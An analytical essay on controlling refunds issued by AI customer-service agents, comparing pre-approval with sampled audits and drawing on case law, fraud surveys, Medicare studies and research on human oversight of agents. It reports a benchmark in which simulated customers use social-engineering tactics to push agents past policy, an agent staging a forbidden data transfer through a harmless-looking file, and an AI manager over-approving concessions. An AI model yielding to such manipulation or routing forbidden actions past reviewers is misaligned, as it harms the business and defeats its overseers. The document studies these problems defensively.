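Many legal systems let people recover money they paid by mistake, because the recipient has gained at the payer's expense without any right to the money. Lawyers call this *unjust enrichment*. The payer's carelessness doesn't usually defeat the claim. In *Kelly v Solari*, an English case from 1841, an insurer paid out on a life insurance policy after forgetting that it had lapsed. The court held that a payer could recover money paid under such a mistake, however careless the payer had been. By the same reasoning, a shop wouldn't lose its claim just because nobody checked the refund in advance.

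However, the court distinguished this from the case of a payer who chooses not to investigate and means the recipient to keep the money whatever the facts are. If a shop's rule is to refund every damage claim under $20 without looking into it, the shop will struggle to argue that it paid one of them by mistake. It could still allege fraud if the customer lied.

An honest customer may also have a defence called *change of position*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, recognised in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* in 1991. It protects people who received money in good faith if their circumstances have since changed so much that making them repay it would be unfair. Spending the $40 on groceries wouldn't normally be enough. A customer who gave the lamp away because the shop had settled the matter would have a better argument.

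Customers who knew their claims were false can't use this defence, but they are the least likely to repay voluntarily. Suing them makes sense only for large sums, not for the price of one lamp. For example, in its *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief*, Amazon accuses an organisation called RBK of stealing more than $4 million of goods through systematic refund abuse.

The law is less settled when software makes the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, a customer's trading program sold currency at about 250 times the market price after a fault in a cryptocurrency exchange's systems. The exchange reversed the trades the next day. The court held that this broke the contract, because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible. To decide whether the customer had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court considered what the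 programmer had been thinking.

That program followed fixed rules, and a court might treat a language model differently. But a shop whose terms call refunds "final" could run into the same problem as the exchange. The shop would do better to state in its terms when it may take a refund back.

### When the agent has promised a refund

If an agent promises something outside the company's policy, the company may have to compensate a customer who relied on that promise. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

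Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the application.

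Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, without deciding that the chatbot had made a contract. The airline had a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate and failed to do so, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on misleading information. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the estimated price with bereavement fares. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant text. A company that provided the text might have a better defence.

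The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada is weak as a precedent. Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases, in a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Business Law Today also notes that it isn't a court decision, but treats it as a useful reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools. The UK's competition authority takes a similar view of businesses' responsibility for their agents.

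Moffatt wanted money that the airline had refused to pay, whereas in a clawback the customer already has the money. The customer's reliance on what the agent said could still matter. Suppose the agent refunds $40 for a cracked lamp after the return window has closed and tells the customer to throw the lamp away. If the customer does so and the shop then takes back the $40, the customer has neither the lamp nor the money. The shop has a stronger claim if the customer still has the lamp. The shop should read what the agent told the customer before asking for the money back.

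### Amazon's repeat charges

Clear terms don't protect honest customers if the company's records are wrong. A US class action accuses Amazon of charging people again for items they had returned. The allegations concern Amazon's returns process in general, whether or not an AI agent made the decisions.

For some returns, Amazon pays the refund as soon as the customer drops off the item, then charges the customer again if the item doesn't arrive in time. Quinn Emanuel, one of the law firms representing customers who sued, alleged in the original complaint, *Abbott v. Amazon* (2023), that Amazon routinely charged customers again even when its own records showed that the item had arrived.

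According to the complaint, a customer dropped off two pairs of sandals on April 24, 2023. Amazon refunded her that day, warning that it might charge her if it didn't receive them. Its tracking records showed the sandals reaching a return centre on April 26, but her order page listed only one pair as received. Amazon sent a reminder in May and charged her $32.16 for the other pair on June 14. When she complained the next day, a support worker confirmed that the item had arrived in April, blamed "some system technical issue" and arranged a refund.

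She got her money back because she noticed the charge and complained. The plaintiffs allege that most customers don't notice. She was also an unusual customer. A declaration filed with Quinn Emanuel's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement and Issuance of Notice* (2026) identifies her as an employee of Zigler Law Group, the other firm leading the case. She later interviewed 71 people about their Amazon returns before the firms sued.

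Amazon denies wrongdoing. It argued that customers had accepted its returns policy, which allowed it to charge them again if they didn't send the item back in time, according to Slashdot's *Amazon To Pay $309 Million To US Shoppers In Settlement Over Returns*. That is a good defense against customers who kept the goods, but a poor one against customers who returned them on time. Amazon also asked the court to dismiss several claims as duplicates of the contract claims, but the judge refused in April 2025. One of those claims was unjust enrichment, the principle that lets a company recover a mistaken refund and can also help customers recover a mistaken clawback.

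The proposed settlement includes a $309.5 million fund. The plaintiffs' lawyers value the settlement at more than $1 billion by adding more than $600 million that Amazon had already refunded or was about to refund, and about $364 million for improvements it promised. The improvements aren't cash, and the $364 million estimate comes from the lawyers' own expert.

The settlement also covers customers who received no refund, a late one or the wrong amount, so these sums don't measure the harm from repeat charges alone. Marsden (2026) reports in *Amazon customers face December 1 deadline over $300 million settlement* that it applies to purchases from September 2017 to February 2026. The court has given only preliminary approval, and the final hearing is on March 16, 2027.

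Amazon has agreed to monitor returns more closely, audit possible technical faults in its refund processing, add automatic and manual backups, and improve its messages to customers. A shop should take similar care before it recharges anyone. It could require a person to approve every clawback, even if its agent pays refunds without approval, because there would be far fewer clawbacks than refunds to check and a mistaken one would take money from somebody who owed nothing.

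### Recovering money after a look-back

The recovery rate has little effect on losses from one-off errors, because the shop finds so few of them. The share of those losses that it gets back is:

sampling rate × catch rate × recovery rate = *pdr* = 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2%

If every customer repaid in full, the share would still be only 4%.

If a look-back after a systematic fault finds a share *s* of the wrong refunds, the shop recovers *sr* of the loss, whatever the sampling rate. The table uses the earlier example of a misread rule that produces 115 wrong refunds before auditors recognise the fault. It assumes the look-back finds them all.

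| | One day's one-off errors | Systematic fault, sample only | Systematic fault, with look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of wrong refunds | $800 | $4,600 | $4,600 |
| Value found | $32 | $184 | $4,600 |
| Recovered if *r* is 50% | $16 | $92 | $2,300 |
| Recovered if *r* is 80% | $26 | $147 | $3,680 |

The look-back recovers 25 times as much as the sample alone. Raising the recovery rate from 50% to 80% is worth about $10 a day on one-off errors, but $1,380 on this one fault. A shop that approves refunds in advance needs look-backs too, because a reviewer who misses a fault once has probably missed it before.

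A search of the records can also pick up correct refunds. Suppose the search for this fault finds 150 refunds, of which 35 were correct because a manager had authorised an exception. If the shop charged all 150 customers automatically, it would wrongly take a total of $1,400 from those 35. Auditors would need 15 hours to check the whole list at 6 minutes a case, which would cost $450. The shop should then tell the other 115 customers why it wants the money back and give them time to object.

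The shop may still decide not to ask for the money back. Recovering $2,300 from 115 customers means collecting an average of $20 each. If a typical customer is worth $100 in future profit, the shop loses money overall once more than 23 of them, or one in five, stop buying from it. Honest customers might well leave at that rate if they receive an unexpected bill for the shop's own mistake. Writing off the loss makes more sense when customers were honest than when they made false claims.

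How completely a company can correct past errors depends on its records. The Amazon settlement divides customers into two groups for this reason. Those whose missing refunds appear in Amazon's data will be paid automatically and share 92.7% of the fund after costs. The rest share 7.3% and have to submit a claim, because the data doesn't establish that Amazon made a mistake. One objector, Erin Weiler, argues that 7.3% is far too little for what the second group may be owed.

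A shop is unlikely to recover its own overpayments years later, since cards expire and the law limits how long it can wait before suing. But if the shop has kept good records and they show that the agent also underpaid customers, it can still pay them what it owes. For example, AARP, a US organisation for older people, reports that Amazon refunded a customer $1,798.81 in 2025 for a television he had bought in 2018.

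## Which method discourages abusive customers

Some customers who make false claims will stop if lying no longer gets them money, which saves the shop money on the claims they would have made. Pre-approval has an advantage here because a customer gets nothing from a false claim that the reviewer rejects. Under an audit, the customer gets the money first, so deterrence depends on later consequences, and there are usually none.

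### How common refund abuse is

The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) put US retail returns at $849.9 billion for 2025 and estimated that 9% of returns are fraudulent. The fraud estimate comes from a survey of 358 e-commerce professionals at large merchants and uses only the answers of those who track such incidents. It excludes "wardrobing", in which a customer wears something once and returns it for a full refund.

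Appriss Retail (2026), which sells software for preventing these losses, put total returns at $706 billion. It attributed 12% to abuse of returns policies and 2% to fraud. The two fraud estimates differ partly because the organisations don't define fraud and abuse the same way. If 9% of the invented shop's refunds were fraudulent, it would lose $3,600 a day to fraud, compared with the $800 it loses to one-off errors. At 2%, it would lose $800 a day to fraud, the same as to errors.

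Many of the people who abuse returns are ordinary shoppers. The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns also surveyed 2,006 people who had returned an online purchase in the past year. 18% admitted sending back an empty box, 20% a decoy item and 27% something they had used. People answer such questions carelessly, so the exact percentages mean little, but 45% also thought it was sometimes acceptable to bend the truth when making a return.

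Customers can also lie to get a refund without returning anything. Payments Industry Intelligence's *E-commerce payments enter the age of managed complexity* says that 61% of merchants surveyed by the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body, reported a rise in refund or policy abuse, most often false claims that goods never arrived. The council's *Global Payments and Fraud Report* (2026) drew on a survey of 1,278 merchant professionals in November and December 2025.

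AI has made false damage claims easier too. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026) reports that buyers in China use AI to generate pictures of damaged goods and claim a refund without returning the item. A court in Hunan convicted a man of fraud for claiming refunds with pictures he had made of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He obtained more than 100 refunds, worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the fruit.

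None of these figures isolates refunds that AI agents granted.

### Customers who keep pressing the agent

Some customers manipulate the agent instead of faking evidence. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents resist this manipulation at a simulated retailer, where the agent has 33 tools and a written policy. Another AI model plays a customer who can't see the policy but wants something it forbids, such as a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The customer has a cover story and a series of tactics to try after each refusal, including claiming urgency, demanding a manager and saying that an earlier agent already agreed.

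The benchmark has 2,852 tasks in 17 families of scenarios, and only some concern refunds or credits. In the basic version, the six models tested failed between 28% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 48% (Mistral Large 3) of the attacks. When the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared tactics, the models failed between 12% and 29% of the time.

In another version, the customer first made an honest, unrelated request, such as naming somebody to collect an order, and started the attack once the agent had helped. Failure rates rose to between 42% and 66%. The length of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the increase. When the researchers spread the basic attack over about as many turns for two of the models, the failure rate was 39.9%, compared with 57.2% after an honest request. Sending the agent the full policy again just before the attack didn't help.

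These figures aren't rates of unauthorised refunds, because an agent also fails if it refuses a request the policy allows. The simulated customer often makes such a request after running out of tactics. All six models date from July 2026 or earlier, so newer agents may do better.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tried two automatic checks that could block the agent's actions, and these lowered the average failure rate from 39% to about 30%. Pre-approval adds a person whom the customer can't talk to. If the customer claims an earlier agent agreed to the refund, a reviewer can look for that agreement in the records. But a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may approve the refund for the same false reason that persuaded the agent.

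Under an audit, a customer who persuades the agent gets the money and can use the same story again the next day.

### When a false claim stops paying

Suppose a customer makes a false claim worth *g*. If the shop discovers the lie, it takes back what it can and imposes a further loss of *F* on the customer, for example by closing the account.

Under an audit, the customer receives *g* straight away. With probability *pd*, an auditor samples the claim and recognises the lie. The customer then loses *F* and, on average, a share *r* of the money:

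expected gain = *g* − *pd*(*rg* + *F*)

The claim stops paying when this is zero or less. Dividing by *g* gives the condition for deterrence:

*pd*(*r* + *F*/*g*) ≥ 1

Under pre-approval, the reviewer recognises the lie with probability *d*. The customer then gets nothing and loses *F*. Otherwise the customer keeps *g*:

expected gain = (1 − *d*)*g* − *dF*

The condition becomes:

*d*(1 + *F*/*g*) ≥ 1

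For a $40 claim at the shop, the penalty has to reach $980 under the audit but only $10 under pre-approval.

A customer could keep making false $40 claims until the shop catches one. Under the audit, that happens on the 25th claim on average. By then the customer has collected $1,000, and they give back $20 and keep $980. Under pre-approval, an average of 0.25 false claims succeed before the first rejection, so the customer gains $10 on average.

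The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a lie as often as they recognise an agent's mistake. They probably recognise lies less often, because a customer who lies tries to make the file look right. The table shows the penalty needed to deter a $40 claim when lies are harder to spot than mistakes.

| Chance that a reviewer recognises the lie | Pre-approval | Audit of 50% of claims | Audit of 5% of claims |
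|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $10 | $80 | $980 |
| 50% | $40 | $140 | $1,580 |
| 20% | $160 | $380 | $3,980 |
| 5% | $760 | $1,580 | $15,980 |

Each row is calculated as if approvers and auditors were equally good at spotting lies, but auditors may have better evidence, for example if a supposedly cracked lamp comes back intact. Suppose auditors recognise 80% of such lies and approvers only 20%. Auditing half the damage claims then requires a penalty of $80 to deter lying, while pre-approval requires $160. The shop could come close to auditing half the damage claims by using a risk-weighted sample that concentrates on them. At a 5% sampling rate, however, the audit would not be the stronger deterrent even if auditors had much better evidence.

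The penalty needed to deter a false claim also grows with its size. For a false $900 claim, it is $225 under pre-approval and $22,050 under the 5% audit, which is another reason to require advance approval for large refunds.

Without a penalty, neither method deters a customer who thinks only about money, because a false $40 claim is worth an average of $39.20 under the audit and $8 under pre-approval. A refused customer can also try again. If a different reviewer judges each attempt independently, the customer has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding within five attempts.

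肖 describes a buyer who tried again after a seller questioned the evidence. The clothing seller, Li Ran, had agreed to refund a garment if the buyer cut it up. The buyer sent photographs in which the cuts were suspiciously neat and the garment's bow was missing. When Li pointed this out, the buyer dropped the request, but asked again the next day and brought in the shopping platform. Li refused, and the platform paid the buyer anyway.

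A shop can make repeated attempts less useful by showing each reviewer the customer's earlier rejections. The trouble of making a claim also discourages some people. Under pre-approval, a false $40 claim isn't worth making if the customer values the time and effort it takes at more than $8. But extra forms and questions take up honest customers' time too.

Customers don't know the shop's sampling rate or catch rate, so deterrence depends on what they believe. Somebody who thinks a person reads every claim may not lie, even if the shop audits only 5% of them. That belief may not last long once other customers report online that nobody checked their claims.

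### What a ban costs the customer

A shop can't realistically fine a customer $980, and the law limits when it can take back the refund, so its usual penalty is a ban. The customer's loss is the value of the account or the time and money needed to replace it, whichever is less. A regular customer may lose saved credit, a subscription and a convenient place to shop, while someone who can open another account in ten minutes loses only that time.

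Suppose opening a new account takes $5 worth of effort. An abusive customer who makes $40 claims until the shop bans the account nets an average of $975 per account under the 5% audit and $5 under pre-approval. If the shop raised that effort to $15 worth, for instance by requiring a phone number that no other account uses, lying would no longer be profitable under pre-approval but would still net an average of $965 per account under the audit.

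Pre-approval therefore suits new accounts. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor whom 肖 quotes, recommends that software handle small, normal requests while people review large orders, new accounts and customers who often ask for refunds. The reviewers would compare the seller's dispatch video, the original product pictures and the delivery records. Abusive customers could get around this by making a few honest purchases first, but that takes time and money.

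Bans also take effect slowly on some platforms. According to 肖, Chinese sellers who want to block an abusive buyer have to submit evidence and wait for the platform to review it. Meanwhile, the buyer can keep ordering and claiming refunds.

A criminal conviction is a much harsher penalty than a ban, but it is rare, because few shops would go to the police over a refund for one lamp. The man in Hunan had obtained more than 100 refunds before he was convicted.

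### Penalising the wrong customer

A refund can be wrong even when the customer was honest. The agent makes the shop's 20 one-off errors a day, and the customers may have told it the truth. If the shop counted every such refund against the customer, it would punish people for accepting money it had offered them. Reviewers should therefore record separately whether the refund was wrong and whether the customer deceived anyone.

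Some honest customers will still look dishonest. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests are false, and reviewers wrongly suspect 1% of the honest ones. Under pre-approval, they accuse 40 liars and nine or ten honest customers a day. Almost one in five of the people they accuse is innocent, which adds up to more than 3,000 innocent people a year. Auditors who check only 5% of refunds wrongly accuse an honest customer about once every two days, but they also catch fewer liars.

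Banning customers only after a second suspicious claim avoids most of these mistakes. If an honest customer makes ten claims under pre-approval, the chance of at least one false accusation is nearly 10%, but the chance of two or more is about 0.4%. Waiting weakens deterrence only slightly, because a repeat abuser collects an average of $20 before the second rejection, instead of $10 before the first. Under the 5% audit, the same abuser would collect $1,960 instead of $980.

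The 0.4% figure holds only if mistakes are independent, and they may not be. Shops try to recognise banned customers by their address, device or payment card, but families and flatmates share these. A shop could then suspect a student after every claim because a banned customer used to live at the same address.

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that analyse company data. It simulates a food-delivery platform where groups of new accounts exploit promotions, while some honest customers share devices, addresses or cards. In some tasks, the agent submits a list of accounts to ban. It earns credit for the fraud the bans prevent and loses credit for the revenue from customers it wrongly banned. The best of 14 models solved 34.8% of all 210 tasks. Because the tasks also cover forecasting and accounting, this score doesn't measure how well AI chooses whom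 to ban, but it gives a shop little reason to let an agent ban customers on its own.

A shop can start with a milder penalty, such as a warning. In Appriss Retail's survey of more than 1,000 consumers, 90% said they would buy again after a warning. People may not act as they say they would, and Appriss sells tools for spotting abusers, but a mistaken warning is clearly less harmful than a mistaken ban. A warning also shows the customer that somebody looks at refunds. The shop can also stop giving a suspected customer instant refunds and wait for the warehouse to inspect each return, provided it still meets its legal deadline for refunds.

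### Medicare's approval rule for ambulance rides

Evidence from outside retail suggests that checking claims before payment can deter false ones far better than pursuing people afterwards. Eliason, League and colleagues (2024), in *Ambulance Taxis*, studied ambulance companies that took patients to dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure. The US insurer Medicare pays for these rides only if the patient can't travel safely any other way, but some companies also carried patients who could have gone by car. Between 2003 and 2017, Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million non-emergency dialysis rides, including legitimate ones.

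For years, the government mainly paid first and sued later. In December 2014, Medicare began requiring prior authorization in three states, which meant a company had to submit evidence of a patient's medical need before Medicare would pay for repeated rides. Medicare extended the rule to five more states and Washington, DC, in January 2016. The researchers compared changes in places where the rule took effect with changes in places that didn't yet have it. They measured the effect of 43 criminal and 26 civil lawsuits in different districts the same way.

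Over two years, prior authorization cut Medicare's payments for these rides by 68% and the number of rides by about 60%. (The paper's introduction gives 68% as the fall in rides, but its detailed estimates show that it was the fall in payments.) Criminal cases cut payments by 19% and rides by 24%. Civil cases had no detectable effect.

Eliason and colleagues explain the difference with a condition much like the shop's. A company commits fraud if the gain exceeds the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the penalty. They estimate that a fraudulent company had a 2.4% chance of facing a criminal case and a 3.8% chance of a civil one. In the 27 cases with recovery records, the government got back 51% of the money owed. The shop's invented figures happen to be similar, with a 4% chance of discovery and a 50% recovery rate.

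The accused companies had received an average of $5.4 million, while the expected financial cost of committing fraud was about $72,000. A company could also spend the money and close before a court ruled. Prior authorization removed most of the gain, so it worked even against companies that had no money left to repay. Medicare rejected 65% of authorization requests in 2015. The researchers found no evidence that patients' health suffered, and could rule out a fall of more than 0.6% in dialysis sessions.

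However, the study compared prior authorization with lawsuits, not with sampled audits. A lawsuit costs $250,000 to $300,000, and a criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The shop can audit a refund for $3 and close an account on weaker evidence. The study also measured the effect of extra lawsuits where fraud was already illegal, so it can't show how much fraud there would be without any threat of punishment.

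Approval was also unusually cheap for Medicare. One authorization covered a series of rides, and a typical patient who used ambulances generated about 20 claims a month, whereas the shop's reviewers have to decide on each $40 refund separately. Ineligible rides were so common that the savings far exceeded the cost of checking. The researchers estimated that the pilot saved more than $300 million in its first two years, while Medicare's chief actuary estimated that running the scheme nationwide would cost $28.6 million a year after the first year.

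### Medicare's audits of hospitals

Another Medicare programme is closer to the shop's audit. Private firms reviewed individual hospital stays after Medicare had paid for them and took back the payment if the patient hadn't needed to be admitted. They earned a share of the payments they corrected. At the programme's peak they audited 4% of admissions, close to the shop's 5%.

Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied the programme's 2011 expansion. Each auditing firm covered its own region, and some audited much more than others. Shi compared neighbouring hospitals that had different auditors because they were on opposite sides of a regional boundary. When the share of admissions audited was one percentage point higher, hospitals admitted about 2% fewer patients. The reduction continued even after the firms cut back their audits.

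Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on these audits. About 90% of the savings came from stays that hospitals no longer billed for, and the rest came from money the auditors took back.

Shi also checked whether hospitals had turned away people who needed care. From 2013, auditors could no longer review stays that lasted past two midnights, counted from the patient's arrival. Patients who arrived at the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to reach two midnights than those who arrived just before, so their stays were more likely to face an audit. Hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight, but these patients were no more likely to return within 30 days, though return visits are only a rough measure of health.

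The saving per dollar leaves out hospitals' administrative costs, which rose by $178 to $218 for every $1,000 Medicare saved, mostly in a single jump at the start. Hospitals spent part of the money on software that checks whether a patient meets Medicare's rules for admission.

A 4% audit rate could change hospitals' behaviour for reasons that don't apply to a customer who lies to get a refund. The auditors targeted suspicious stays, so an unnecessary admission faced a much higher chance of review than 4%. A hospital also files so many claims that it can expect some audits every year, and it can't easily reopen under another name. When Medicare takes back a payment, the hospital has already paid for the patient's care, so it loses more than it stood to gain, while a customer who has to repay a false $40 refund is no worse off than before the claim.

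Many of the unnecessary stays were also honest mistakes that hospitals could avoid by checking more carefully, and the audits gave them a reason to pay for the software. A shop can therefore learn more from the programme about how organisations correct errors than about how to stop people lying.

### False pledges at a call centre

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1994 field experiment that tested what happens when people stop seeing the results of audits. It took place at a company whose employees phoned people to ask for charitable donations. The employees earned bonuses for pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company called back a share of the donors to check. It deducted false pledges from the employee's pay and reported them to the employee and the supervisor each week.

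In June 1994, the company cut the call-back rate from 10% to 5% at 12 of its 16 sites. At the other four, it raised the rate to 25% to measure false pledges more accurately, but varied how many of the results it reported to employees. Neither the employees nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. At one point, employees at one of the four sites received no reports of false pledges, even though the company was checking more calls.

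The researchers counted a pledge as suspicious if, for example, the supposed donor denied making it or the phone number was disconnected. Normally, about two of every 100 pledges that the company checked were suspicious. When employees saw no audit results, the number rose by about three per 100 the following week. Differences between higher reporting rates mattered less. For each suspicious pledge that the company didn't report to an employee in the first week, that employee recorded about 1.3 more in the second.

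Many employees didn't respond. At the site without reports, 16 of the 39 employees surveyed increased their suspicious pledges between the first and second weeks. Employees with a good opinion of the company responded less than those with a poor one. Employees who thought it would be hard to find a similar job responded more, although they had more to lose. The company set different reporting rates at random for the four sites but didn't assign employees to sites at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

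The experiment also suggests that the shop's condition for deterrence overestimates how many people would cheat. At a 10% call-back rate, an employee who invented a pledge usually kept the bonus and, if caught, generally lost only that bonus. The formula therefore predicts that nearly all employees would cheat, unless they feared dismissal after many false pledges, but suspicious pledges were rare. Many customers will also be honest whatever the sampling rate, so the $980 penalty matters only for those who would lie if it paid.

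Audits discourage abusive customers only if those customers find out about them. If an auditor finds a false claim and the shop writes off the $40 without telling the customer, the customer learns that the lie worked. Even if the shop doesn't pursue the money, it can send a message saying that it reviewed the refund and found a problem, which costs almost nothing. Nagin and colleagues calculated that three employees sharing their experiences could soon have worked out that checks had stopped, and customers can share theirs with thousands of strangers online.

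### Regular customers, strangers and the agent

The call-centre employees, hospitals and procurement officers in Punjab all had something to lose if they were caught. The employees used their own names and expected to come back the following week, the hospitals had permanent buildings and Medicare accounts, and the officers had careers. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a regular customer with a valuable account. Under the 5% audit, someone who makes two false claims a year has less than an 8% chance of being caught that year, whereas a hospital that admitted two unnecessary patients a day would almost certainly hear from the auditors.

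Strangers are more like the ambulance companies that spent the money and closed. A ban or a bill two days after payment has no effect on somebody who has already abandoned the account. Approval works better for these customers because the shop doesn't need to find them again. A shop could require approval for the first few refunds on each new account and then switch to audits. It could still require approval occasionally, without notice, so that a good record doesn't guarantee payment.

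The hospitals changed because they expected more audits, but an AI agent changes only when somebody corrects its rules. The correction can also discourage customers, including those no auditor would have sampled. Suppose auditors find that the agent refunds damaged lamps without asking for photographs. If the shop changes the refund tool to block refunds without photographs, such claims stop working for everybody, including people who open new accounts. This removes the gain from the false claim, as prior authorization did for the ambulance companies, but nobody has to read each request.

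Some customers will then try another trick, such as generating the photographs with AI or claiming that the lamp never arrived. The shop can respond by asking for the item back or checking the courier's delivery record. But if a false claim looks the same as an honest one in all the shop's records, auditors won't find a rule to correct, and a reviewer who sees the claim before payment will probably approve it.

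## How well reviewers catch wrong refunds

The invented shop's reviewers recognise 80% of the wrong refunds they look at. This catch rate determines how many errors pre-approval stops and how soon an audit finds a fault. In two 2026 experiments, neither of which tested refund staff, people supervising AI agents refused between about a third and three-quarters of the actions they should have refused.

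### An AI manager in Anthropic's shop

One experiment involved real refunds, but the approver was an AI model. Anthropic's Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's offices, selling snacks and novelties to employees. Some of them tried to talk it into giving things away. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius got an AI manager called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from giving discounts indiscriminately. Seymour Cash told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions.

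Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. A shop should count every kind of concession when it judges its approvers, because discounts alone would have made this approval step look like a success.

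A careful reviewer could approve eight out of nine requests, since even a perfect approver at the invented shop would accept 98% of refunds. Anthropic doesn't report how many requests deserved a refusal, so nobody can calculate the manager's catch rate. But it does suggest that the business may have started making money in spite of the manager, and it notes that the manager and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

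Both used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and newer models may be stricter. Still, a shop that has a second copy of its agent approve refunds shouldn't expect an independent check. This arrangement also isn't pre-approval as defined here, because no person looks at the refund.

### People approving one action at a time

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background. They supervised an AI assistant that proposed 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

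Thirty-four of the participants had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 out-of-scope actions they saw, or 40%, and spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Some of these approvals were arguably sensible. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well want. They approved 32% of the other out-of-scope actions. Refund reviewers have a written policy to apply, so their personal preferences should matter less.

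Another 35 people first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing whether the agent could do it, had to ask, or could never do it. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. They were more lenient than the other participants but felt about as much in control, and Yan can't say exactly why they were more lenient. A shop therefore can't learn its catch rate by asking reviewers how closely they check.

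Reviewers can catch an error only if they see the evidence for it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a harmless-looking file that it had earlier filled with the raw invoices. The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four displays.

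| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions refused | Legitimate actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

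Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last two displays contained the same facts, and the difference between them could be chance, because the researchers' 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to 4 points more. Stating the overall effect also didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of steps, and both groups approved 7 of the 30.

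For a refund, the statement might read, "This order has already had a $40 refund, and this request would pay another $40", with links to both payments. A reviewer who sees only "Refund $40 for cracked lamp" can't notice the earlier payment.

The better displays also led people to reject more legitimate actions. At the rates in the last row, the shop's approvers would stop 15 of the day's 20 wrong refunds and reject 139 correct ones. The real figures would probably be lower, because half of the actions in the experiment were forbidden, which gave people reason to be suspicious. But even at a much lower rate, mistaken rejections would outnumber the wrong refunds, so a second person should confirm each rejection before the agent tells the customer. Under an audit, the customer already has the money, so a false alarm only takes up the time needed for another look.

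### What happens after hundreds of approvals

Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions and Hossain's made 12, but if seven people share the shop's queue, each of them reviews about 143 refunds every day.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who completed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. When the researchers divided the reviews into tenths by experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

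The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have correctly learned to trust code that was getting better. Yu and colleagues think carelessness is more likely, partly because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the researchers had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't show that reviewers missed more errors.

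They suggest rotating reviewers and having someone check long runs of approvals by the same person. Long runs are normal at the shop. With 2% of refunds wrong and a catch rate of 80%, a careful reviewer has a 20% chance of approving 100 refunds in a row. The chance of approving 300 in a row is below 1%, so a run of that length is a better reason to check the reviewer's work.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if reviewers do tire. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of cases, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20%. With that number set at 50, when the reviewer checked all 125 actions in the test, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 72% of actions and the software approved the rest, 22% of the dangerous ones got through.

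The result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people, but the simulation is still useful for thinking about the shop's queue. Suppose each of the seven reviewers tires at this rate and starts fresh every morning. Over 143 refunds, a reviewer would catch 59% of the wrong ones. With half as many refunds, the catch rate would be 93%. Reviewing only half the refunds would therefore catch more errors if that half contained at least 63% of the wrong ones. If the shop picked the half at random, reviewers would catch fewer errors than if they reviewed everything.

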